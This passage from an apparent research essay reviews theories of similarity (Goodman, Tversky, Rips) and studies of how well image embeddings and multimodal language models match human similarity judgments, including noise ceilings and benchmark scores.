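Similarity between classes often survives training on labels quite well. *Label Embedding Network* (2017) describes label embeddings learned during training on CIFAR-100, in which the closest label to "bottle" was "can" and the closest to "man" was "woman". Networks confuse classes that look alike, and until training removes those confusions, they can bring the embeddings of similar labels closer together.

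Larger networks and newer designs show the same tendency. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) compared the final weights for each pair of classes in eight types of vision network. The most similar classes tended to be close relatives in WordNet, not just members of the same broad category, such as "animal". In networks where this pattern was stronger, the similarities also better matched the mistakes the networks made.

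Filus and colleagues used the cosine similarity between label weights, the measure that Nielsen warns against, but the two findings can both hold. Nielsen proves that a network with the same probabilities and very different cosines always exists, while Filus and colleagues looked at the networks that training produced. Weight decay probably discourages the arbitrary shifts in Nielsen's proof, since the total size of the label weights is smallest when they average zero. The match between the cosines and the networks' real mistakes is also a check that does not rely on the cosine alone.

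Training on labels is more likely to preserve similarities within a class when its members fall into visibly distinct kinds. Yang and colleagues proved this for a simple network trained on four well-separated clusters with only two labels. After training, items from one cluster lay much closer to each other than to items from the other cluster with the same label. The proof requires specific conditions, and the team's experiments on real images gave mixed results. The unlabelled kinds within each class stayed distinct in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. The learning rate and the strength of weight decay also affected how distinct they were.

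The length of training also matters. In the same experiments, the embeddings first grouped images by how they looked, and grouping by label became dominant later. Stopping early, or using a version of the model saved before collapse, should therefore preserve more of the visual similarity within classes, but may reduce accuracy.

Label training can work well when the label depends on the qualities that people compare. That may be why training on beauty ratings alone did no harm in the IBM team's photograph experiment. A diagnosis is different, because two melanomas can share a cause and look nothing alike.

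## Do people agree on what is similar?

Given a skin lesion as the query, a doctor searching for the same disease and a patient searching for the same appearance could reasonably choose different neighbours. Comparing an embedding with human judgements of similarity assumes that people share one sense of similarity. Philosophers and psychologists have debated this assumption since the 1970s, and several experiments have since measured how often people agree.

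### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a claim that two things are similar is incomplete until it specifies in what respect. Once it does, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, "these photographs are similar in that both show moths" means no more than "both photographs show moths".

Goodman argued that counting shared properties cannot show which things are more alike. Suppose that a property is simply a class of things, and that the world contains only an orange butterfly, a brown butterfly and a lorry. The two butterflies share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three things. The orange butterfly and the lorry also share two classes. In a world of $n$ things, every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

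The argument counts every arbitrary grouping as a property, but most people would say that "being this butterfly or that lorry" isn't one. Excluding such groupings means deciding which properties matter, and Goodman held that this changes whenever the context or people's interests change. At an airport check-in desk, for example, a spectator may group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

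An embedding makes such a decision for everyone at once, through how far it spreads items out along each property.

Goodman also thought that laboratory experiments create a measure of similarity more than they reveal one, though he accepted that if several methods put colours or tones in nearly the same order, that order is a reasonable standard under laboratory conditions. The same concern applies to triplet judgments. If thousands of online workers say which of two moths looks more like a third, their answers define similarity for people doing that task, and a museum curator might need a different measure.

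### Tversky's features

The psychologist Amos Tversky also rejected the idea of one fixed similarity, but replaced it with a formula. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described each item as a set of features, not as a point in space. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of items $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The first term covers the features that both items have, the second those that only $a$ has, and the third those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the three terms. Tversky expected people to focus on the item they are asked about, which makes $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.

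Take the block letters E and F, with their straight lines as features. E has four lines, and F has the same lines without the bottom one. Let each line count 1, with $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$:

| Question | Shared lines | Only in the first letter | Only in the second letter | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is F to E? | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8 |
| How similar is E to F? | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 0.8 − 0 = 2.2 |

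The formula predicts that people judge a less prominent item to be more similar to a more prominent one than the other way round. Tversky tested this with 21 pairs of countries. For one pair, 66 of 69 Israeli students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Preferring one wording is not quite the same as judging similarity differently. But two further groups of 77 students rated the same pairs in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

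The effect also appeared in people's mistakes. Thirty-two people saw pairs of letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were the same. One letter of each pair was a standard they knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained all the lines of the standard.

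### Why a distance cannot be asymmetric

An embedding could represent each letter by four numbers, one per line, with F at (1, 1, 1, 0) and E at (1, 1, 1, 1). The distance between them is 1 in both directions, because $(0-1)^2=(1-0)^2$, and their cosine similarity is 0.87 in both directions. Moving the letters doesn't help, since a distance always gives one value per pair. If that value has to match both 2.8 and 2.2, it will be wrong by at least 0.3 in one direction.

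Some similarity formulas, such as the bilinear similarity from early image search, avoid this by treating the query and the stored item differently. When brown in the query could match white in the stored picture, a search with the brown horse gave the white horse a score of 0.390, while a search with the white horse would give the brown horse only 0.350.

Asymmetry matters less for triplets than for ratings of pairs. Each triplet question compares two candidates with the same reference, so it never sets "F is like E" against "E is like F". If the prominence of a set of features is the sum of its parts, as in the letter example, we can rewrite Tversky's formula for a candidate $x$ and a reference $r$:

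$$S(x,r)=(\theta+\alpha+\beta)\,f(X\cap R)-\alpha f(X)-\beta f(R)$$

The last term is the same for both candidates, so replacing $\beta$ with $\alpha$ there can't change which one is chosen. This makes the score symmetric without changing the answer to any triplet. An embedding with enough numbers per item can reproduce the order of any symmetric score, so the asymmetries in Tversky's formula don't limit triplet accuracy. This holds only if the features keep the same weights from one question to the next.

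Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tversky borrowed an example from William James to question whether similarity does too. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not alike at all. If an embedding places Jamaica and Russia each at a distance of 1 from Cuba, they can be at most 2 apart. Tversky thought such cases raised doubt but did not refute the inequality, because it is hard to test with rankings or ratings.

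### Do the other items change the answer?

Tversky also argued that similarity depends on which other items are present. Two groups of 35 people chose the country most similar to Austria from three options, and only one option differed between the groups:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary and Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary and Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

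Tversky argued that the third country changes how people group the set. When Poland is present, they notice the divide between communist and non-communist countries and group Austria with Sweden. When Norway is there instead, they pair it with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden. Sweden and Norway together got 40% in the second group, nine points less than the 49% Sweden got alone in the first, which is a difference of about three people out of 35. When researchers later repeated Tversky's experiments, they found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points, and it disappeared once they ruled out this kind of substitution. The Austria example is therefore weak evidence that the alternatives change similarity itself.

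A separate experiment avoids the problem because people rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, instead of choosing between options. The average rating was higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. Tversky's explanation was that people notice "European" as a shared feature only when some countries in the list lack it. The statistical evidence was modest, but the result suggests that people might rate two butterflies in an image collection as more alike after someone adds moths.

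### How a comparison selects its own respects

Psychologists took Goodman's objection seriously because many of their theories relied on similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agreed that similarity is very flexible but argued that it isn't arbitrary. In their account, comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people compare them.

They describe comparison as a process in which people recall only a small part of what they know about each item, match up the parts that correspond, and test whether something true of one item also holds for the other. Someone comparing England with the United States might think of English football and then remember that the American team had recently played in the World Cup, a fact that might never have come to mind without the comparison. In an example they take from another researcher, several aunts look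 at a newborn nephew, and each sees the features of a different ancestor.

Medin and colleagues also thought that Goodman overlooked the usefulness of general claims of similarity. If an unfamiliar snake looks more like a rattlesnake than like a garter snake, it is sensible to keep away even without knowing which shared property matters. A similarity judgment that combines many properties supports guesses about properties nobody has checked. Explanation by example relies on the same reasoning.

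This account fits ordinary embeddings badly. A network computes an image's embedding once, from that image alone, and reuses it in every comparison, so the network can't give more weight to wing shape when the other picture is a moth and to colour when the other picture is a flower.

The weights can change between uses, though. Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2023), in *Deep Perceptual Similarity is Adaptable to Ambiguous Contexts*, argue that no single measure can suit every context. In medical images, for example, differences in colour may come only from how a laboratory prepared the sample. To test whether a measure can adapt, they invented 20 contexts, each a random ranking of six ways to alter an image, such as rotating, blurring or darkening it. A blurred copy might count as closer to the original than a rotated copy in one context and further from it in another.

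In one experiment, the trained networks were left unchanged and only a weight for each feature was learned. Agreement with invented similarity rankings improved in 99% of cases, with little loss on a separate test against human judgments. The experiment shows that one network can support many notions of similarity, but because no person made the rankings, it doesn't show that these include the ones people use.

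### More like a coin, more likely a pizza

People can also judge how similar something is to a category separately from whether it belongs there. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) describes in detail the best-known demonstration, by the psychologist Lance Rips in 1989. Participants heard about a round object three inches across, halfway in size between a US quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. Some said which of the two it was, and others said which it was more similar to.

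In the first task, 63% chose the category whose members vary in size, such as pizzas, but in the second, 69% chose the category with a fixed size, such as quarters. The law fixes the size of a quarter, so a three-inch quarter is impossible, while a three-inch pizza is only unusual. But the three-inch object differs in size from every quarter by two inches and from every pizza by at least two inches, so by size alone it is closer to quarters in general.

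The size of the effect is uncertain. Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, summarises Rips's similarity judgments as about equal for the two categories. When Smith and Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, 67% of people chose the variable category for membership and 50% for similarity. An object described only by its diameter is also strange to judge, and when Smith and Sloman added that it was silver-coloured, the difference vanished and about three-quarters of people chose the coin category in both tasks.

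Thibaut and Dupont's own experiment is closer to the problem of image search. They taught 22 students to sort unfamiliar shapes into two categories. The rule depended on whether a shape's four legs were grouped as one and three or as two and two. This small detail was much less noticeable than the upper part, which was often mushroom-shaped in one category and angular in the other. The students then judged new shapes that had the legs of one category and the upper part of the other.

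For 11 of the students, each distinctive upper part had appeared in only one category during training. Ten of them put the new shapes in the category that matched the legs but judged them more similar to the other category. The other 11 students had seen a few exceptions during training, and only two of them did this. Thibaut and Dupont concluded that people use the same process for both tasks but sometimes apply it to different features.

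*The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* found that knowing how a category's attributes cause one another affected categorization much more than similarity judgments. A diagnosis is a category of this kind, since a disease causes its symptoms.

Part of the meaning gap therefore exists within people. A dermatologist may know that a lesion is a melanoma and still think it looks more like a mole, and no single distance can express both judgments. But this doesn't explain every odd neighbour. If a system already restricts its results to melanomas, the label no longer competes with appearance, and the system can choose the melanoma that looks most like the query. The brown neighbour of an orange butterfly is a failure to do this, because an orange butterfly with the same label was available.

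Labels aren't perfectly stable either. Hampton reanalysed an experiment in which people decided whether items belonged to everyday categories such as "fish" or "sport". They often disagreed about borderline items, and some changed their answers a month later.

### How often do people agree?

By these arguments, people could disagree about similarity in many ways, but in practice they often agree. Gordo and Larlus (2017), in *Beyond instance-level image retrieval*, asked 35 people to judge 3,000 triplets of photographs of everyday scenes. Each person saw a query and two other pictures, and either chose the one whose scene was more similar to the query's or said that neither was a better match. The instructions deliberately did not define "similar".

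A person's choice matched those of the others 89.1% of the time on average. Agreement was 87.3% on a set of 50 triplets that 25 people judged. The scores cover only triplets on which the person and at least one other had picked an image, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. Asking about scenes also steered people towards what the pictures showed and away from details such as colour, so it partly determined in advance the basis on which they compared the images.

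An image network trained on ImageNet agreed with people 64.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for random choices. The gap between 64% and 89% is large, but the test was hard for that network. Both candidates came from the query's 50 nearest neighbours in a closely related embedding, so the network had already placed both close to the query. It might have done better on randomly chosen pictures, but Gordo and Larlus expected that both candidates would then usually be irrelevant.

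Similarity computed from captions that people had written for parts of each picture was a good substitute for human judges because it followed their choices closely. A network trained to reproduce that similarity did significantly better than the ImageNet network.

### Experts and novices

Agreement may be lower on specialist images. Mrabet and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *On Agreements in Visual Understanding*, collected 45,360 ratings of search results for 200 medical and general pictures. Raters used five labels, from "very different" to "very similar", and decided for themselves what was important in each picture. The measure was the share of pairs of ratings that fell on the same side of a dividing line:

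| Images | Raters | Different or only graphically alike, against at least somewhat similar | At most somewhat similar, against similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 computer scientists | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| Medical, open to non-specialists | 2 medical librarians | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Medical, intermediate | 2 doctors and 2 librarians | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Medical, expert | 2 doctors | 81.6% | 62.7% |

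The two doctors disagreed because they judged similarity by different criteria, and Goodman would have said that they were answering different questions. One, a radiologist, treated two images as similar if they showed similar conditions in the same organ. A different abnormality in that organ made them only somewhat similar, and a healthy organ made them alike only in shape or colour. The other, an immunologist, relied mostly on whether the images were healthy or abnormal.

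The table can't show that expertise reduces agreement, because each group rated different images. The experts' 62.7% also comes from only two doctors' ratings of results for two or three pictures, because Mrabet and Demner-Fushman measured agreement on a random tenth of each group's queries and the expert group had only 24. The measure doesn't subtract chance agreement, which would be at least 50% for two people who divide the images in the same proportions.

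Studies of learning give better evidence that expertise changes what people consider similar. After practice, the students in Jacoby and Kellman's experiment rated skin lesions with the same diagnosis as more alike. Medin and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, while experts grouped them by underlying principles. Children differ from adults in a similar way. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back.

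### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given that people answer some triplets differently. Let $p_t$ be the share of people who choose the first candidate in triplet $t$. A model has to give one answer, so its best option is the more popular one:

$$\text{noise ceiling}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max(p_t,\;1-p_t)$$

Suppose that ten people judge each of four triplets:

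| Triplet | Votes | Best possible model | Chance that two of the ten people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 7 to 3 | 70% | 53% |
| 4 | 5 to 5 | 50% | 44% |
| Average | | 77.5% | 69.4% |

The highest possible score here is 77.5%, which a model gets by always giving the majority's answer. Such a model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, because individuals sometimes differ from the majority. It can therefore score higher than the typical person without understanding similarity better than people do.

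The highest achievable score depends on which answers researchers score against. If they keep only the majority's choice for each triplet and drop ties, it rises to 100%, so a score of 75% would leave considerable room for improvement. If they score against individual answers, 75% would be close to the maximum.

We can use the same reasoning to estimate the best possible score on Gordo and Larlus's photographs, leaving aside people who picked neither image. If every triplet were equally hard, agreement of 89.1% would mean that about 94% of people gave the majority answer, since 0.942² + 0.058² ≈ 0.89, and the ceiling would be about 94%. If people were instead unanimous on 78% of the triplets and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 89.1%. The true ceiling lies between these two values, so the ImageNet network scored only about a third of the way from guessing to the best possible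 score.

Estimating a ceiling requires several answers to each triplet. If three people answer a triplet at random, at least two will always agree, so the estimated ceiling for such triplets would average 75% when the true one is 50%. Liu and colleagues' butterfly study collected only one answer per triplet, so we can't tell from its data how often a second person would have agreed. Their best model's 76.2% could be close to the ceiling or well below it.

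Calling disagreement "noise" also implies that it is random, but the two doctors' disagreement was not. Suppose that half of a group always judges butterflies by colour and the other half always by shape. When the two criteria conflict, the votes split evenly and the ceiling is 50%, but a model given each person's group could be right every time. Researchers can distinguish random from systematic disagreement by asking the same people again later. If people repeat their own answers but still differ from each other, a single embedding for everyone is the wrong target for those triplets.

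## How closely do current embeddings match human judgments?

Everyday objects give the clearest answer, because researchers have measured how much people disagree about them. THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each of 1,000 random triplets from it, 25 people chose the odd one out. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because people disagree, the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach, is 67.2%. Guessing gives 33.3%, so a score of 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

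### Better classifiers were not more human-like

Muttenthaler and colleagues gave this test to a wide range of networks, all from 2022 or earlier. Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at matching people's choices. The correlation between the two scores was 0.099, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Better classifiers did score higher on triplets the team built from the broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100, where the labels determine which item is the odd one out.

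The team then compared networks that differed in one respect at a time:

| What differed | What stayed the same | Effect on the match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Network design | Substantial |
| Network design | Training objective | Little, although classification accuracy varied |
| Number of parameters | Family of designs | None visible |

Self-supervised networks learn without labels, often by treating two altered copies of one photograph as a matching pair. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also push the embeddings of different photographs apart. They matched human judgments better than three networks that use only the matching pairs, even though those three were better classifiers.

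In networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the class scores matched human judgments better than the layer just before them, which is the usual source of embeddings.

Training data also mattered. Networks trained on EcoSet, a photograph collection meant to make networks see more as people do, matched people less well than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on captions, or on larger and more varied collections, generally did better, but this advantage was inconsistent in the raw embeddings and became clear only after the team fitted a simple transformation to people's answers. Even then, the caption-trained networks all reached between 60% and 61.5%, whether they had seen 400 million images or 6.6 billion.

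Most networks matched human judgments well for animals and food but badly for sports equipment and royal objects. On triplets where people's answers were very consistent, ImageNet networks made many mistakes, while caption-trained networks made almost none. The caption-trained networks' remaining mistakes were therefore mostly on triplets that people found ambiguous.

THINGS scores are limited evidence about the meaning gap because the three photographs in a triplet always show different kinds of object. The test can show whether an embedding puts dogs nearer to cats than to candelabras, but not whether it puts one dog near the dogs that look like it. An embedding that put all the images of each class at a single point could still score well. I would treat THINGS scores as evidence about similarity between classes, and the skin lesion and butterfly results as evidence about similarity within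 them.

### What newer models score

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) repeated the test on 45 models with 500 THINGS triplets. Fifteen of the models were encoders, which turn an image into an embedding, and the cosine similarities between embeddings determined the odd one out. The other 30 were multimodal language models, which received the three photographs in one numbered picture and named the odd one out in text.

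Athreya and Malladi took 86.3% as the ceiling, which seems too high. *THINGS-data* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports that ceiling for the same person answering a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, but only 67.7% to 68.9% between different people. The lower figure applies if each target is one person's answer, as it is for most triplets in the collection, because a model has no information about whose answer it has to match. Athreya and Malladi describe their target as the most common human choice. The ceiling would be higher if each choice were based on many people's answers, but few triplets in the collection have that many.

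The last two columns show how far each model gets from guessing to the ceiling, under either assumption:

| Model | How it answers | Score | Progress to a ceiling of 68% | Progress to a ceiling of 86.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier | Embedding | 42.6% | 27% | 17% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | Embedding | 43.2% | 28% | 19% |
| CLIP, the best encoder | Embedding | 49.8% | 48% | 31% |
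| Claude Sonnet 5 | Text | 48.8% | 45% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Text | 52.4% | 55% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, the best model | Text | 56.2% | 66% | 43% |

With 500 triplets, each score has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points, so small differences mean little. The best encoder gets about halfway to the more plausible ceiling, and the best language model gets about two-thirds of the way. CLIP, from 2021, did at least as well as the later SigLIP (45.6%) and SigLIP2 (43.4%), which also learned from captions. These results give no evidence that newer encoders match human judgments more closely.

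Ten of the 23 commercial language models beat the best encoder, but one company's models did not improve steadily. GPT-5 scored 53.1%, GPT-5.4 fell to 39.2%, and GPT-5.5 rose to 56.2%. The small GPT-5-Nano scored 54.6%, within the margin of error of the best models. A model that always answered "1" would match GPT-5.4's score, because the odd one out was in first position in 39% of the triplets. None of the seven small open models beat that score.

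The match also depends on what people are comparing. In a second test, which asked only about the colour of three chart marks, DINOv2 was the best encoder at 70.0%, while CLIP scored 50.8%. The models' rankings agreed weakly across the study's four tasks, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62, so a model that matches people's judgments of objects may not match their judgments of colour.

### A model's answers and its embeddings can disagree

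The highest scores in that table do not come from embeddings. Nearest-neighbour search depends on distances, and a language model that gives good answers may still have poor internal distances.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared the two directly. For 48 objects, they built one table of similarities from a model's odd-one-out choices, counting how often it paired two objects, and another from the cosine similarities of its internal features. They then correlated each with a table built from people's choices:

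| Model | Match with people, from its choices | Match with people, from its features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, images and text | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1, text only | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Qwen2-VL's two tables correlated with each other at only 0.38, so the model could apparently judge similarity in a way that its distances did not reflect. This is probably because answering a question lets a model weigh features differently for each comparison, which a fixed distance doesn't allow.

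Athreya and Malladi's result for Qwen2-VL is hard to reconcile with this, because the version of the same size scored 31.7% in their test, slightly below chance. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Each pair among 48 objects occurs in 46 triplets, so a weak preference can add up, and a habit of naming the same position partly cancels out. But averaging can't create a preference that isn't there, and differences in the prompts or in how the images were shown probably matter as well. Until someone runs both tests with the same prompts, scores based on answers should have a wider margin of error than the published one.

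### What people and networks compare

Agreement scores don't explain what causes a mismatch. One way to find out is to describe each object by a short list of numbers, none of them negative, where each number stands for one property. The similarity of objects $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the products of their numbers:

$$S_{ij}=\sum_{d}x_{id}\,x_{jd}$$

The probability that a person pairs $i$ with $j$ and leaves out $k$ is then:

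$$p(\{i,j\}\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

A computer searches for the numbers that best predict people's answers, and researchers name each property, or dimension, by looking at the objects that score highest on it. Hebart and colleagues used 4.7 million of these answers to obtain 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "colourful".

An invented example shows how the same properties with different weights produce different answers:

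| | Vehicle | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| Fire engine | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey bus | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Network** | | | |
| Fire engine | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Grey bus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For people, the fire engine has a similarity of 4 to the bus and 1 to the strawberry, and the bus and the strawberry have a similarity of 0. The formula gives a 94% chance that people pair the fire engine with the bus. For the network, the 4 and the 1 are swapped, so it has a 94% chance of pairing the fire engine with the strawberry.

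In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier. Most of the dimensions behind people's choices were semantic, concerning what an object is, while most of the network's were visual or a mixture of the two. People's similarities and the network's correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. CLIP had a smaller visual bias than VGG-16.

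Here the network relies too much on appearance, whereas the original complaint about the meaning gap was that it relies too little. Both can be true because people were making different kinds of comparison. When people compare a fire engine with a strawberry, they go mostly by what the things are. When they compare two moles with the same diagnosis, knowing what they are doesn't help, and an untrained person can only go by appearance. The network fails in both cases because its weights suit neither comparison. *When AI "thinks" like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes the problem with everyday objects as a difficulty with things that are related in meaning but look different. The institute's researchers have tried to fix this by retraining models on human judgments.

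A larger follow-up complicates the picture of networks as mainly visual. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each, using 22,248 THINGS photographs. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models, and online workers looked at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions and judged what the images had in common:

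| | Dimensions that most models share | Dimensions specific to one or a few models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, or both semantic and visual | 80% | A small minority |
| No recognisable pattern | 4% | 78% |
| Main source of variation | Differences between kinds of object (78%) | Differences within a kind (71%) |

The first two rows compare the most and least shared dimensions, and the last row compares the top and bottom tenths. When the team split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, the more shared half matched people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time and the less shared half 37%. Both figures are low, but the difference was consistent across models.

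The specific dimensions are a concern for anyone who shows neighbours to users. They contribute as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones do, they vary mostly among items of the same kind, and people usually can't tell what they represent. This is consistent with a model ranking members of a class partly by features that mean nothing to people. The team didn't test this directly, because the human answers compare only different kinds of object.

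Language models seem to err in the other direction. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision and derived 66 dimensions for each model. People had dimensions for "white", "red", "tubular" and "spherical" that the models lacked, while the models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and frozen treats. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, which was given only descriptions of the objects. But Gemini was given photographs, and colour, shape and texture were still less prominent in its choices than in people's. On everyday objects, people seem to fall between an image classifier that relies on appearance and a language model that relies on categories.

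### Aligned Machine and the trouble with its annotators

Aligned Machine, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests the embeddings that search systems use for words and pictures. Each question presents two pairs of items, and the task is to pick the more similar pair. A pair is two words, two images, or one of each. Over three months, 115 volunteers recruited through social media answered 25 questions each, for a total of 2,875 judgments. A model's answer is the pair with the higher cosine similarity, and random guessing would score 50%.

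The seven text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons, and the five image-text models on 52% to 57%. The gap is partly an effect of the scoring, because the text models answered only the word questions, while the image-text models' scores average all three types:

| Type of question | Different questions | Answers | Answers per question | Image-text models' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
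| Two images in each pair | 100 | 1,039 | 10.4 | 58.5–63.5% |
| A word and an image | 672 | 917 | 1.4 | 51.5–56.1% |
| Two words in each pair | 100 | 919 | 9.2 | Lowest, some below 50% |

The image-text models did about as well on images as most text models did on words. Text models are better at comparing words, but the benchmark is not evidence that they match human judgments better in general.

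The bigger problem is that people barely agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Of the 161 questions with exactly two answers, 85 (52.8%) had matching answers. Chance alone would give about 50%, so kappa is (0.528 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.056. A version of kappa for three answers gave 0.077. Li and colleagues call this modest agreement and point out that 75.7% of the questions with several answers had a majority. That percentage is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because an odd number of answers to a two-way question always produces a majority.

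Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the team made the questions. They shuffled words from an established list and paired them at random, so the words in most pairs have little in common. Someone might have to decide whether "violin" and "courage" are more alike than "cabbage" and "winter". Such a question may have no sensible answer, in which case a mismatch with human judgment isn't a fault in the model.

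The low kappa affects some scores more than others. Most questions with two or three answers must be mixed ones, because the other types averaged nine or ten answers each. If mixed questions were all equally hard, agreement of 52.8% would put the best possible score against individual answers at about 62%. If people were unanimous on a few questions and evenly split on the rest, it would be 52.8%. The image-text models' scores of 51.5% to 56.1% on these questions may be close to the ceiling, and are almost no evidence of how well the models capture similarity.

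The word questions are somewhat more informative. The variance that Li and colleagues report for questions with six or more answers implies that two people would agree roughly 60% of the time. A model scored against individual answers could then reach at most about 60% to 72%, and the best text model already scores 69%. The ceiling would be higher against the majority's answer. But with only 100 word questions, a score near 69% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so even the ranking of the text models is uncertain. The benchmark shows that the models compare words better than chance, but I don't think it can yet show how far they are from people.

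### Materials and medical images

Tests on specialist images are smaller. *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, compares people with GPT-4o on triplets of materials. The model's choices matched the human ones 47% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The model was also more consistent than people. A six-dimensional model accounted for all of GPT-4o's choices, but a model of that kind fitted people's choices much less well. Du and colleagues also found greater consistency in a model, with a noise ceiling of 73.8% for Gemini Pro Vision's choices and 67.2% for people's. Random answers from the model therefore can't explain a mismatch with people, and the model may be applying its own criteria for similarity fairly consistently.

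For medical images, the closest comparable figure still comes from Liu and colleagues' chest X-rays, where the embeddings closed less than a fifth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on triplets judged by people. Results on everyday objects are a poor guide here, partly because a caption-trained network learns from far more text about dogs and fire engines than about shadows on a lung. The radiologist and the immunologist who rated search results also judged similarity by different criteria, so a single score for agreement with doctors would hide which doctors the model agrees with.

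### Is the mismatch shrinking with scale?

The evidence that scale helps comes from models' answers. *CogGym (2026)* compares models with people across many cognition experiments, only some of which concern similarity. It measures fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's responses that a model's responses account for. Among open-weight models, whose parameters are public, larger models fitted people better, with a correlation between size and fit of 0.81 for text experiments and 0.73 for image experiments. Newer models also fitted better, but mostly because they were larger, and release date added no consistent benefit once size was taken into account. In 94% of the experiments, models still matched people less well than two halves of the human participants matched each other.

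Athreya and Malladi found less benefit from size, since GPT-5-Nano did as well on object triplets as far larger models. They also found that greater accuracy did not make models' mistakes more human-like. They asked 45 models to identify 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. The people got 71.9% right, and 34 of the models were more accurate. They then used kappa to measure how much a model's failures overlapped with people's, beyond what its accuracy alone would produce. Pairs of people averaged a kappa of 0.489, and only four of the 34 models reached that level. The most human-like was Claude Opus 4.6, with a kappa of 0.589 and 77.5% accuracy. SigLIP was more accurate, at 83.8%, but had a kappa of only 0.365.

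There is little evidence that larger models or training sets bring embeddings closer to human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models with more parameters did no better, and that training sets differing sixteenfold in size gave similar results. In the 2026 study of 162 vision models, those with more widely shared dimensions matched people better (a correlation of 0.76), but neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how widely shared its dimensions were.

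Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a similar pattern when they tested whether people could understand the features inside six image networks. In one task, participants saw examples of what a feature responds to and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. They scored 86 on the features of an ordinary classifier (chance is 50) and between 71 and 80 on those of four general-purpose networks of the same size, including CLIP and DINOv3. How well a network's similarities matched people's broad categories predicted how understandable its features were. Its match with people on fine visual likeness did not predict this, and neither did its performance on other tasks. Six networks are too few to settle the matter, but fine likeness is what a user sees when two neighbours share a label.

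Larger models are getting better at answering questions about similarity, at least on average, but the distances inside image encoders have not clearly moved closer to people's judgments since 2021. A search system can benefit from the better answers if it retrieves candidates by distance and then uses a language model to choose among them, but not if it shows the nearest neighbour directly.

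## Do mismatched neighbours make people trust a prediction less?

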